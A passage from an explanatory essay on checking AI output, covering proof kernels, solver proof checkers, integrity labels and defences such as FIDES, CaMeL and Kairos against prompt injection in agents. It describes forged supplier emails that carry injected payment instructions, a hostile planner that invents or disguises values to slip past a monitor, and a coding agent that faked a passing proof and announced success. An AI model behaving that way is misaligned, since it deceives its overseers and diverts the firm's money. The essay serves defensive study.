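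Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher adopted the method after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One of its programs decided whether a network of points and lines can be drawn flat without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network for which the program had answered no, together with such a drawing. The algorithm was correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly. Mehlhorn and Näher then made the program justify both answers. For a yes it gives the equivalent of a drawing, and for a no it points to a part of the network that matches one of two small patterns that have no such drawing. Users need to understand why those two patterns rule out a drawing, but not the much harder theorem that every network without such a drawing contains one of them, because that theorem only guarantees that the program can always find a witness.

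With a checker, a producer's wrong answers take up time but never reach the records. Signal65's 280 jobs could only bound how often a model fails, whereas a checker examines the answer that the firm is about to use. If a model finds the right divisor in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, the firm gets a checked answer after five attempts on average. The firm also loses time when the model gives a right answer with a faulty witness, because the checker rejects that too.

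### Kernels, programs with proofs, and checked translations

For many claims, the natural witness is a proof written in enough detail for a program to check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People write such proofs in programs called proof assistants. A proof assistant may contain a lot of possibly faulty code that searches for proofs, but only a small part of it, the kernel, determines what counts as a theorem.

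*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes the design that Robin Milner worked out about half a century ago. "Theorem" is a type of data that only the kernel's functions can create, and those functions are the rules of inference, so the search code has to call them to produce a theorem. This is rule E1 in another setting, with theorems as the protected records and rules of inference as the only certified procedures. Lean, the proof assistant that most AI-written mathematics now uses, also has a kernel, but it stores each proof as an object that other programs can check again.

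Proof-carrying code applies the scheme to software. An untrusted supplier delivers a program with a proof that the program obeys a safety policy the recipient set in advance. The recipient's computer checks the proof and then runs the program. If a model writes a script for the monthly payroll report, for example, the policy might forbid writing outside one folder. A single check of the proof then covers every later run of the script, whereas the numbers 47 and −9 can be used to check only one answer. The proof would still not show whether the payroll figures are right.

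In translation validation, a program checks each run of a translator rather than the translator itself. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, also rewrite the code to make it faster, and a faulty rewrite can change what the program does. Regehr and Livinskii describe one such checker, Alive2, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*. Alive2 takes a function before and after a rewrite and tries to prove the rewrite correct or incorrect. More than 600 issue reports for the LLVM compiler link to it. Because the compiler supplies no witness, Alive2 has to find the proof itself, so it is a much larger program than the divisor checker and has more room for bugs.

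Regehr and Livinskii point out that false alarms are easy to find because someone looks into each one, but nobody notices a missed alarm. To find missed alarms, they generated random functions, altered each one slightly, and kept the pairs that gave different results when run. Alive2 should flag every such pair. A firm can test its own checkers the same way. If a model converts the ledger to another file format, a program can compare the two files entry by entry, and the firm can test that program by giving it conversions with a changed date or a missing payee.

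### Thirteen million lines that nobody has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of it. Anthropic reported that November, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the proof is over 13 million lines long. That is about five times as long as Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. Reading the proof at one line a second, without stopping, would take a person five months.

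Nobody has to read the proof, because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step. People do need to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. In this case the statement fits on one line, and its meaning has been settled for centuries. Few clerical tasks that involve so much work can be specified so briefly.

Even AI producers still publish many proofs without formalizing them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Three retractions are too few to compare papers with and without Lean code, but a sign error is the kind of mistake Lean's kernel would have caught if the code had covered that step.

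### Checkers for solvers that nobody trusts

In November 2026, AI agents also built the checkers in a project by Tobias Philipp of the German security firm secunet. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) starts from a weakness in Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus turns a program and its specification into a series of logical formulas, each describing, in effect, something going wrong. It accepts the program if another tool, the solver z3, finds every formula unsatisfiable. A solver can support a "satisfiable" answer with an assignment of values that anyone can check, but an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to check, and dozens of recorded bugs in z3 have made such answers wrong.

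A proof fills this gap. Take two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment of true or false to x and y satisfies all four of these lines: (1) x or y; (2) x or not y; (3) not x or y; (4) not x or not y. A solver can prove this in two steps. The first adds "x" as line 5, citing lines 1 and 2. If x were false, line 1 would make y true, and line 2 would then fail. The second cites lines 5, 3 and 4. Line 5 makes x true, so line 3 makes y true, and line 4 fails. Each step lists the lines it uses in order, so the checker doesn't have to search for them, which keeps it small enough to be formally proved correct.

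Philipp's agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, modified z3 so that it writes a proof with each "unsatisfiable" answer. They also wrote the checkers, about 87,000 lines of Rust and 45,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle, along with the proofs that the checkers are correct. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code or the proofs. Most kinds of solver proof have two separately written checkers. Where z3 can't justify a step, it writes an explicit hole in the proof, and any hole fails the check.

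The tests used 3,726 formulas from 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted z3's proofs for 3,710 of them, and a separate chain of verified tools certified the other 16. Checking took about as long as running Verus itself, about 22 minutes compared with 23. The agents also modified clingo, a solver for a different kind of logic program. Both of its checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and the other 31 produced no valid proof. These results show that the method can cover real solver output in a tolerable amount of time. They don't predict how much it would cover for other people's programs, because all 20 packages were the project's own.

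A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable doesn't show that Verus sent z3 the right formula, so Philipp added translation validation, in which another program recomputes each formula from an earlier stage of Verus's work and compares it with the text that z3 received. Four of six rounds of review found faults in the logical rules behind this program, although it had reported complete success every time. In one round, a reviewer constructed a spurious formula that was both validated and certified, because two trusted programs read the same text differently. The earliest stages of Verus's translation remain trusted, and Philipp lists three known bugs in them.

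### Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof in Lean, written with AI assistance. Both Lean's kernel and a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, accepted it.

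De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) gave the explanation a week later. Lean's kernel failed to check some parts of one complicated kind of data-type definition, so a person could get it to accept any statement. De Moura calls this a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. nanoda checked those parts but omitted a different check, and Kumar's proof exploited both omissions. The maintainers of nanoda had already fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

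Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a small example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a correction within an hour. They later made the kernel test these definitions more strictly, added the false proof to a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, and arranged for Lean's online checking service to run an up-to-date nanoda by default. Some people had suggested restricting the part of Lean that had let the bad definition in, but de Moura rejected this because that part is untrusted by design and an attacker could bypass it. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from, just as a gate has to reject a bad entry.

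A second checker seems to be worth having to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. De Moura thinks the method still works, since the false proof needed two unrelated bugs and current versions of both programs would have stopped it. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that then fails to start. In August, researchers at OpenAI used AI models to look for further bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught most of what they found, which partly answers Paulson. But release notes from Lean (2026) describe a new kernel bug with a false proof that nanoda also accepted. Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, was free of that bug, but it had shared the July bug because the relevant part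 was copied from the official kernel. The question of shared mistakes comes up again when one model reviews another's work.

The longer-term fix is to prove the checker correct. In October Lean's developers released con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that nothing con-leche accepts can lead to a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. This is somewhat circular because the official kernel checked the proof, but the result could mislead only if the official kernel had failed on exactly this proof. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis,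 a famous conjecture that bears on prime numbers, appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it, as Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

Software can report the wrong result even when the kernel inside it is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean placing check marks beside a nonsensical few-line proof because of a bug in how Lean cut up text, outside the logic of the kernel. Similarly, in an early version of Philipp's project, somebody could swap the commands that ended the program with "verified" and "rejected", and the altered program still passed its own formal verification. When Philipp later tested the whole system with planted defects, the checkers rejected every false proof, but he found six flaws in the ordinary software around them. For example, a lock on the specifications covered one way of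 editing a file but missed another. His agents then fixed the flaws.

These bugs matter more when the producer is a model, because its many attempts against a flawed checker in effect search for the flaw. Breitner writes that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Agents do use easier methods, however. Philipp cites a report of a coding agent that silenced a failing proof by adding an assumption and then announced success, and a research system whose model learned to do much the same. These systems now commonly filter for such assumptions, but Philipp's tests showed that filters can miss cases too.

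### True theorems that nobody wanted

Even a perfect checker establishes only the statement it was given. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of it in Lean and proved that version. Natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. If "p + q equals n" is written as "p + q − n is 0", the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even number n from 6 upwards, although they add up only to 6. All six kernels on the online service correctly accepted the proof, because the statement they were given was true.

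In this case the error is in the specification. Clark and Wilson's two judgements are whether a program meets its specification and whether the specification suits the firm. Proofs can now settle much of the first, even for programs that no person has read, but people still have to make the second. A specification in Philipp's project also had a gap. It required that whatever the checker accepted be correct, but not that the checker accept correct proofs, so a checker that secretly rejected some correct proofs would still have met it.

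A program can also cause the mismatch by accident, if it misreads its input. Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. Given a file whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, it answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a proof that was valid, but for a different problem from the one in the file. To catch such errors, the checker should read the original input itself instead of relying on the producer's version. The invoice gate does this when it looks up order 5021 in the firm's own records.

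In mathematics, people disagree about what the formal text has to match. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that certain solutions of the equations of fluid flow break down, and report that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written one. They also argue that, because ordinary mathematical prose is ambiguous, translating it faithfully is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. Hales nonetheless lists the result among the theorems with formal proofs. The two positions are compatible because the theorem is proved if the Lean statement expresses what mathematicians mean by it, even if the published article takes a different route or contains a gap. But the Lean proof is less useful than readers might think if they want to learn from the article or reuse one of its steps.

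A specification of an existing system can be tested against that system. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents rewrite in Lean the functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Before anyone tried to prove anything about a rewritten function, the agents compared it with the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent had to approve the finished work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed. Sampling inputs can miss a rare difference, so the evidence that the Lean copy matches the real program is weaker than the proofs. Such testing would still have exposed the false Goldbach statement, since trying the number 20 is enough. A firm can similarly run a new validity condition over last year's ledger, where it already knows which entries were wrong.

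### Summaries and judgement calls

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but finding a good witness for a new problem takes ingenuity. As of 2010, they had no certifying algorithm that was fast enough for the standard problem of deciding whether a network stays connected after losing any two points, although fast algorithms without witnesses existed. They also proved that every program can be given a witness of a kind if somebody has a formal proof that the program is correct. This doesn't help with a language model, because nobody has such a proof for one.

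Much office work is hard to check because nobody can write down ψ, the condition for a correct output. Suppose a model summarises a 40-page lease for a manager. The firm can require a quotation from the lease for every sentence of the summary, and a program can check that each quotation appears on the page the model cites. This catches invented clauses, but it doesn't catch a sentence that misstates what its quotation means, because that requires a judgement about meaning. It also doesn't catch omissions. The summary might give the rent and the term correctly, with exact quotations, but leave out the clause that lets the landlord double the rent after a year. To check that nothing important is missing, a program would need a definition of "important", which depends on what the manager plans to do with the building.

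A second model's review of the summary may well expose errors, but it isn't a witness, for the same reason that a second model can't be a gate.

A judgement call is harder still to check. Suppose a customer owes $2,000 and is 90 days late, and a model recommends writing off half the debt. A program can check the amount, the date and the customer's payment history, but no record yet shows whether the customer will pay, and the year's books will close before one does. The firm can replace the judgement with a rule that debts lose half their value after 90 days, which a few lines of code can check. But if the rule is a poor guide to which customers pay, every entry will pass the check and the total will still be wrong.

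## Integrity labels and what a model has read

A checker needs something to compare an output with, and sometimes the firm has nothing suitable. Suppose the chair supplier writes that it has changed banks. The new account number may be well formed and belong to a real account, but the firm's order and delivery records can't confirm that the account is the supplier's. The firm can still refuse to use outside mail to determine where it sends money. Integrity labels automate that refusal. A label records how much the firm trusts the source of a piece of data, and software carries the label along as programs copy and combine the data.

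### Biba's rules

Kenneth Biba set out the standard rules for such labels in 1977. Every object, such as a file or a record, has an integrity level, and so does every subject, which is a running program. Write i(s) for the level of subject s and i(o) for the level of object o. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, gives the strict rules as two conditions:

- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

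Under Biba's rules, a program reads only data at its own integrity level or above, and writes only to records at its own level or below. When it copies data, the destination's level therefore can't exceed the source's. This is true of every copy in a chain, so no series of copies can carry data into a record above the level of its original source. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, shows that these are the military's secrecy rules with high and low swapped. The secrecy rules keep information in secret files from flowing into public ones, and Biba's keep unreliable information from flowing into reliable records.

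Biba's low-water-mark rule lets a program read anything but lowers its level when it does. After s reads o, its new level is

min(i(s), i(o)).

The condition for writing stays the same and applies to the lowered level.

Suppose the firm gives its supplier register, which holds the payment details, level 3. Outside mail and the agent's working notes get level 1. The agent starts at level 3, because it has read only the manager's instruction to deal with the day's post. When it opens the supplier's e-mail, its level drops to min(3, 1) = 1. It may still write a note for the manager, but the system blocks it from putting the new account number in the register, because the register's level is higher than the agent's. The block doesn't depend on the wording of the e-mail, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding a prompt injection more cleverly. Under the strict rules, an agent at level 3 couldn't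 have opened the e-mail at all.

Biba disliked that a program under the low-water-mark rule can lose permissions it needs just by reading, and can regain them only by restarting. For an agent, a restart means a new session with an empty context.

The system also refuses the change if the supplier really has moved to another bank. A person or process must first raise the level of the new number, and Biba's rules don't cover that step. This was Clark and Wilson's main objection in 1987. In a business, nearly all orders, invoices and payments begin as outside input, and the ledger exists to record them. In Biba's scheme, an unconstrained data item has a low level and a constrained data item a high one, so every entry needs an upgrade. A trusted process outside Biba's model has to perform the upgrade, and the model doesn't specify what that process must check. Clark and Wilson's rule C5 covers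 this step. They concluded that a lattice, the mathematical term for this kind of ordering, isn't sufficient to characterize integrity policies.

Sandhu's survey of lattice models partly supports them. He notes that systems typically handle a sanitizing process between two levels as an exception outside the lattice. He also describes a scheme by Lipner that applied secrecy and integrity levels to ordinary commercial data processing. The scheme needed extra constraints and had to let one group of programs break the rule on writing.

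### A planner and a reader

Several recent agent designs apply the low-water-mark rule to the model's context, which is all the text the model has received so far. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents one called FIDES, which labels every message and tool result trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Any combination that includes U data is also U. Before a consequential action such as a payment, FIDES checks that the context and the arguments that matter are all T. An agent that has read outside mail fails this check, just as the agent at level 1 can't write to the register.

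This rule alone would take away most of an agent's powers as soon as it opened a web page. The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, reduces the problem by splitting the work between two models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and calls the tools, but never receives untrusted text. The other, the reader, processes that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's answers in variables, which the planner refers to by name.

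For example, a manager asks the agent to record the invoice in today's e-mail from the chair supplier. The planner has a tool fetch the e-mail into a variable, has the reader extract the order number and the amount into two more variables, and passes those to "record invoice". If the e-mail contains a hidden instruction to change bank details, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't change anything. The worst it can do is return a false order number or amount, which the gate then compares with the firm's own records.

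CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the whole plan in advance. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

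The policy is necessary because a fixed plan doesn't control the values that pass through it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that an attacker doesn't need to give the agent an instruction. An invoice that lists the attacker's bank account can divert the payment while the agent follows the steps the user intended.

Fixed plans also don't suit every task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data are. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not data-independent, because the planner can't know which tools it needs until it knows what is on the list. FIDES therefore lets the planner open a variable and read it, but doing so lowers the planner's context label to U. The planner can also ask the reader for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

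### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, which simulates banking, messaging, travel and office tools. It has 97 user tasks and 629 cases with an attack planted in the data. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped every attack with its policy checks on, but that practical attacks succeeded with the checks off. The security therefore came from the checks, while the variables made the agent more useful when the checks were on. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1.

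Later work has measured how much label checks reduce task completion. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, running GPT-4.1, for comparison with its own system. Girrens and Wang built SPA, which, like CaMeL, plans everything before it acts but can reuse results from earlier requests. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended labels to the shell, the command line through which agents run programs, and tested the result with GPT-6.2 Sol. The table shows task completion in tests without attacks, where no person approved any action.

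| System | Test | Source | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with them | Attacks that succeeded despite them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Hempel and colleagues | 82.7% | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | Girrens and Wang | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo tasks spread over several requests | Girrens and Wang | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| FlowSh | 17 office tasks | Kim and colleagues | 94.1% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
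| FlowSh | Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | Kim and colleagues | 77.9% | 61.8% | not tested |

CaMeL's baseline is an ordinary agent with no defence, SPA's is SPA with its checks off, and FlowSh's is an agent in a sandbox that allows everything. Despite these differences, the pattern is fairly clear. The checks stop nearly all the attacks, but they reduce the number of tasks the agents complete by between a fifth and a little over half.

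Much of the loss occurs in tasks that need outside data. Without an approver, FlowSh completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, but just 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Girrens and Wang likewise attribute most of SPA's loss to plans that pass untrusted tool results into actions that require trusted input. Paying a supplier's invoice requires such a plan, so better engineering can't eliminate all of the loss.

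Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons understate the benefit of labels, because in practice a firm would require a person to approve each consequential action, such as a payment, by an ordinary agent. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without needing approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, one with simple labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%, mainly because it gives its planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid actions that need approval. By this measure, labels increase the useful work an agent does alone, provided the firm would otherwise have checked every consequential action.

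Other successors to CaMeL also report better results. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent that, with its checks on, completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the model write programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler can reject code that uses data from the wrong source. They report completing more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL across a range of models.

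### Labels that spread

Integrity labels can fall automatically but must be raised deliberately, so untrusted marks accumulate. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that fetches a research paper and is then refused permission to append a summary of it to a local file, even though the user asked it to.

The shell makes this worse, because one command can open many files and start other programs. FlowSh tracks which files and sites a command uses but not what the command does with their contents, so it treats everything the command wrote as possibly influenced by everything it read. It counts a file as read in full if the command opens it, and it gives all data from a site such as GitHub one label, although many people publish there. Kim and colleagues compared FlowSh with a less precise scheme that marks every shell output as both untrusted and secret. With no approvals, FlowSh completed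 61.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and the less precise scheme completed 21.3%.

Labels also have to outlast the session. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves the details of a supplier's invoice on Monday and is asked on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the saved note has lost its label, the attacker's account number in it looks like the agent's own knowledge. FlowSh therefore stores labels with files, and SPA stores them with each saved result. SPA shows the later planner only a description of the result and hides the value until an approved plan needs it. A long-lived agent with such labels accumulates material that it can read but can't act on.

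### Raising a label on purpose

Most work with outside data therefore needs endorsement, a deliberate and authorised raising of the data's integrity label. The gate endorses an invoice when it accepts it as matching the order and the delivery. When there is nothing to compare the data against, as with the new bank account, a person may have to endorse it.

One endorsement can replace many separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless e-mail containing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the e-mail as untrusted text, a person has to approve all ten actions. If the person endorses the e-mail first, the agent can complete the tasks without further approval. But the endorsement covers the whole e-mail, including any task the person overlooked.

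An integrity label protects nothing if an attacker can trigger an endorsement. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, propose a strict rule to prevent this, as part of a design for agent memory that they haven't yet implemented. The owner may give a standing permission, such as one to pay the rent every month, but it applies only if no untrusted text has entered the context from which the model proposes the payment. Otherwise, for example if the context includes a malicious e-mail, the owner must approve the exact payment.

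Zhou and colleagues protect endorsement with the programming language. In their example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only data of type "Trusted", and only the function that fetches records from DBLP can create such data. The model may write a program that sorts or filters the records, but the compiler rejects any program that adds a made-up one. The kernel of a proof assistant protects theorems in the same way.

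Endorsement can also be too easy to overlook. FIDES has an optional exception that lets an answer with few possible values, such as yes or no, pass a check that longer text would fail, because an attacker can convey so little through it. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a given run can't tell whether such an exception was intended or is a leak. They make endorsement an explicit command in the program, so that a reviewer can find every place where it happens. A small answer can also do a lot of harm if an important action depends on it. For example, one false "yes" can be enough to get a supplier's quote accepted.

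### Tracing one value through a model

Ordinary software can copy a label together with a value. A language model takes in its whole context and outputs new text, and nobody can reliably determine which part of the context a given number came from. If the agent has read both the supplier register and a forged e-mail and then outputs an account number, the number may have come from either. Hempel and colleagues describe tracking individual values through a model as an open problem.

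One approach is to give everything the model outputs the lowest integrity label in its context. This is safe, but it makes low labels spread as fast as possible. Garby and colleagues use the same rule but let programs copy a conversation or start an empty one, so the programmer can keep untrusted text in a separate conversation.

The other answer is to compare the output with values whose source is known. Hempel and colleagues look for an exact match, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The match fails if the agent writes "two thousand" where the trusted record has "2000", even though the value is right. It also wrongly succeeds if an attacker supplies a number that appears in a trusted record.

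Tracking labels is easy to get wrong even outside the model. Garby and colleagues found two ways CaMeL can leak secrets. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only on the branch that runs, so when the balance is high and the program skips the change, "rich" keeps its public label although it now reveals something about the balance. The same gap could leave a trusted label on a variable whose value an attacker had influenced. The second leak is in the software around CaMeL's interpreter, which retries failed programs without tracking labels. Whether the policy blocked a program can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated retries can reveal all of it.

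Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language and a proof, checked in Lean, that covers every program written in it. They proved a form of noninterference. For integrity, this means roughly that an attacker who controls the untrusted inputs can't influence results labelled as trusted, though the attacker may still affect whether the program finishes. Explicit endorsements weaken the integrity guarantee but not the protection of secrets.

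### The planner as a trusted component

All these designs restrict what untrusted data can do to an agent, but many have no defence against the planning model. Costa and colleagues trust the language models, the user's messages and the tool descriptions. Kim and colleagues also trust the models. Kolluri and colleagues trust the user, the planner's model and the tools, and say that CaMeL makes the same assumptions. Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow.

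The assumption goes back to Biba's rules. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the low-water-mark rule assumes that a program may pick up bad data from its sources but doesn't introduce any itself, and the ring rule, which lets a program read anything without lowering its integrity level, assumes that the program processes its inputs correctly. The ring rule suits a certified gate, since people have read its code. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, which can output a false number after reading only true ones.

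Suppose the manager asks an agent like FIDES to pay the chair supplier, and the planner fills in an account number it made up before reading any outside text. Its context contains only the manager's trusted request, so the number gets the label T and the check passes. The label is the same whether the planner made a mistake or has a hidden tendency from training to send money to that account. The planner is therefore a trusted component, even though no one has certified it.

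The FlowSh experiments test part of this problem. Once an attack reached the model's input, Kim and colleagues gave the attacker complete control of the model's output, and FlowSh still blocked all 40 attack runs. The result covers a model that turns hostile after reading untrusted text, because its label has fallen by then, but not a model that is hostile while its label is still high. For that case, Kim and colleagues suggest stricter policies, such as refusing to send secrets to unauthorised recipients even if the agent has read only trusted data. They expect such policies to require more approvals.

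Hu and colleagues change the label instead. Their rule gives anything the model writes the lowest authority among its inputs, and counts the model as an input with the lowest authority of all. A model-written summary therefore has the lowest authority even if every document behind it was trusted, and only the owner can raise its authority. A payee must come from a source with enough authority, so the system refuses an invented account number just as it refuses one from a forged invoice.

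### Kairos

Kairos, a system by Hempel and colleagues, has a similar rule, and they report test results for it. They assume that the agent, including its model, may be fully adversarial. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and a monitor outside the machine controls every change to the user's files and every network request. Scripts that the agent writes must pass through the same monitor as ordinary tool calls.

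The monitor keeps a set of trusted values. The set starts with values from the user's task and the policy, and it grows only when the agent reads from a source that the firm has declared trusted. Write Tᵢ for the set after event i. If that event brings in a value v from a trusted source, then

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ∪ {v}.

The agent's output cannot add anything to the set. Before the monitor releases an action, each value that controls the action, such as a payee or a command, must match something in the set. The action's other content may come from any source, so an agent can still send the manager a summary of an untrusted e-mail.

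If the firm declares its supplier register trusted and the agent looks up supplier 118, that supplier's account number joins the set and the agent can pay it. The set doesn't include an account number from an e-mail, or one that the planner made up before reading anything. A label on the context misses the made-up number.

When the policy leaves open whether to allow an action, the monitor refers it to what Hempel and colleagues call the oracle. The oracle is a second language model in their tests, but it can be a person. It is the only point of endorsement, and it can release the action but can't override an explicit prohibition. It has to read untrusted text to decide, so an attacker can try to persuade it.

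On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of the tasks, about the same as the undefended agent's 82.7%. When Hempel and colleagues removed the oracle and refused everything the policy didn't approve, attack success didn't change measurably, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. The oracle therefore roughly doubled the share of tasks completed without measurably weakening security on this test. When an attacker used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated that instruction as permission for whatever the document contained.

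These figures, like the results for the other systems, come from attacks planted in data. None of the experiments used a planner that worked against its operator from the start. Hempel and colleagues claim that their guarantee that nothing leaves the virtual machine without the monitor's release holds for any agent, but their check on values assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise them. Disguise is most dangerous for secrets, because an encoded password no longer matches the one the monitor checks for. It is less useful for attacking integrity, because a disguised account number doesn't match the trusted set and the monitor refers it to the oracle.

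A hostile agent could more easily misuse a value that is already in the set. The register also lists the printer's account number. Once the agent has looked it up, a $2,000 payment to the printer for the supplier's chairs would contain only trusted values. To stop that payment, the firm still needs a gate that compares the payee with the order.

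## Staging an agent's changes and committing only valid ones

The invoice gate checks one proposal at a time, but some jobs need several changes that are valid only together. For example, an agent merging two expense categories must change the list of categories, move the old entries and recompute the monthly totals. After the first step, some entries refer to a category that no longer exists, so a gate that required valid records after every step would stop the job. Software can instead give the agent an isolated copy of the records, test the copy when the agent finishes, and then publish all the changes or discard them all.

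In databases, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. Committing a transaction publishes its changes, and rolling it back discards them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the term to a series of model and tool steps, which commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves the required invariants.

Write s for the published records, s′ for the copy when the agent has finished, and A for the validator, a program that accepts or rejects the copy. The published records then become

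s′ if A accepts s′, and stay s otherwise.

If A accepts only valid states, the published records stay valid whatever the agent does to its copy. This is the same argument as for the gate, applied to a whole copy of the records instead of the model's text. It holds only if the agent can't write to the published records or alter the validator, and s doesn't change while the agent works.

A validator has a harder job than the invoice gate. The gate writes the ledger entry itself, so the model can get only a few fields wrong. An agent working on a copy can alter anything in it, so the validator has to check everything the firm cares about, including records unrelated to the task.

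### Data pipelines on branches

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that compute tables from other tables. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) uses one that computes table A from New York taxi data and then table B from A. If a run replaces A and then crashes before replacing B, both tables are intact, but readers get the new A with a B that was computed from the old A.

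On Bauplan, the data platform where Tagliabue and Greco work, an agent's run avoids this in four steps:

1. The platform opens a branch, a private version of the data. The branch points to the same files as production and stores only what changes, so it costs little to create.
2. The pipeline reads production data but writes A and B to the branch.
3. A verifier, which the data's owner has written, examines the branch and returns true or false.
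4. If the answer is true, the platform merges the branch into production in a single step. Otherwise production keeps the old A and B.

Tagliabue and Greco deliberately broke a pipeline by giving it incompatible versions of two Python libraries, then asked agents to repair it with tools for reading logs, querying tables, creating branches and starting runs. Success varied greatly between models, and some, such as GPT-5-mini, failed, but no failure disrupted the production data. Tagliabue and Greco present this as a demonstration of feasibility, not a benchmark. The experiment tests whether failed work stays out of production, which depends little on the verifier. A hostile agent could repair the libraries and also change one taxi fare in a thousand, and a verifier that only counted rows and checked column types would accept the result. The method is named after proof-carrying code, but its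 verifier receives no proof and tests only the conditions the owner thought of.

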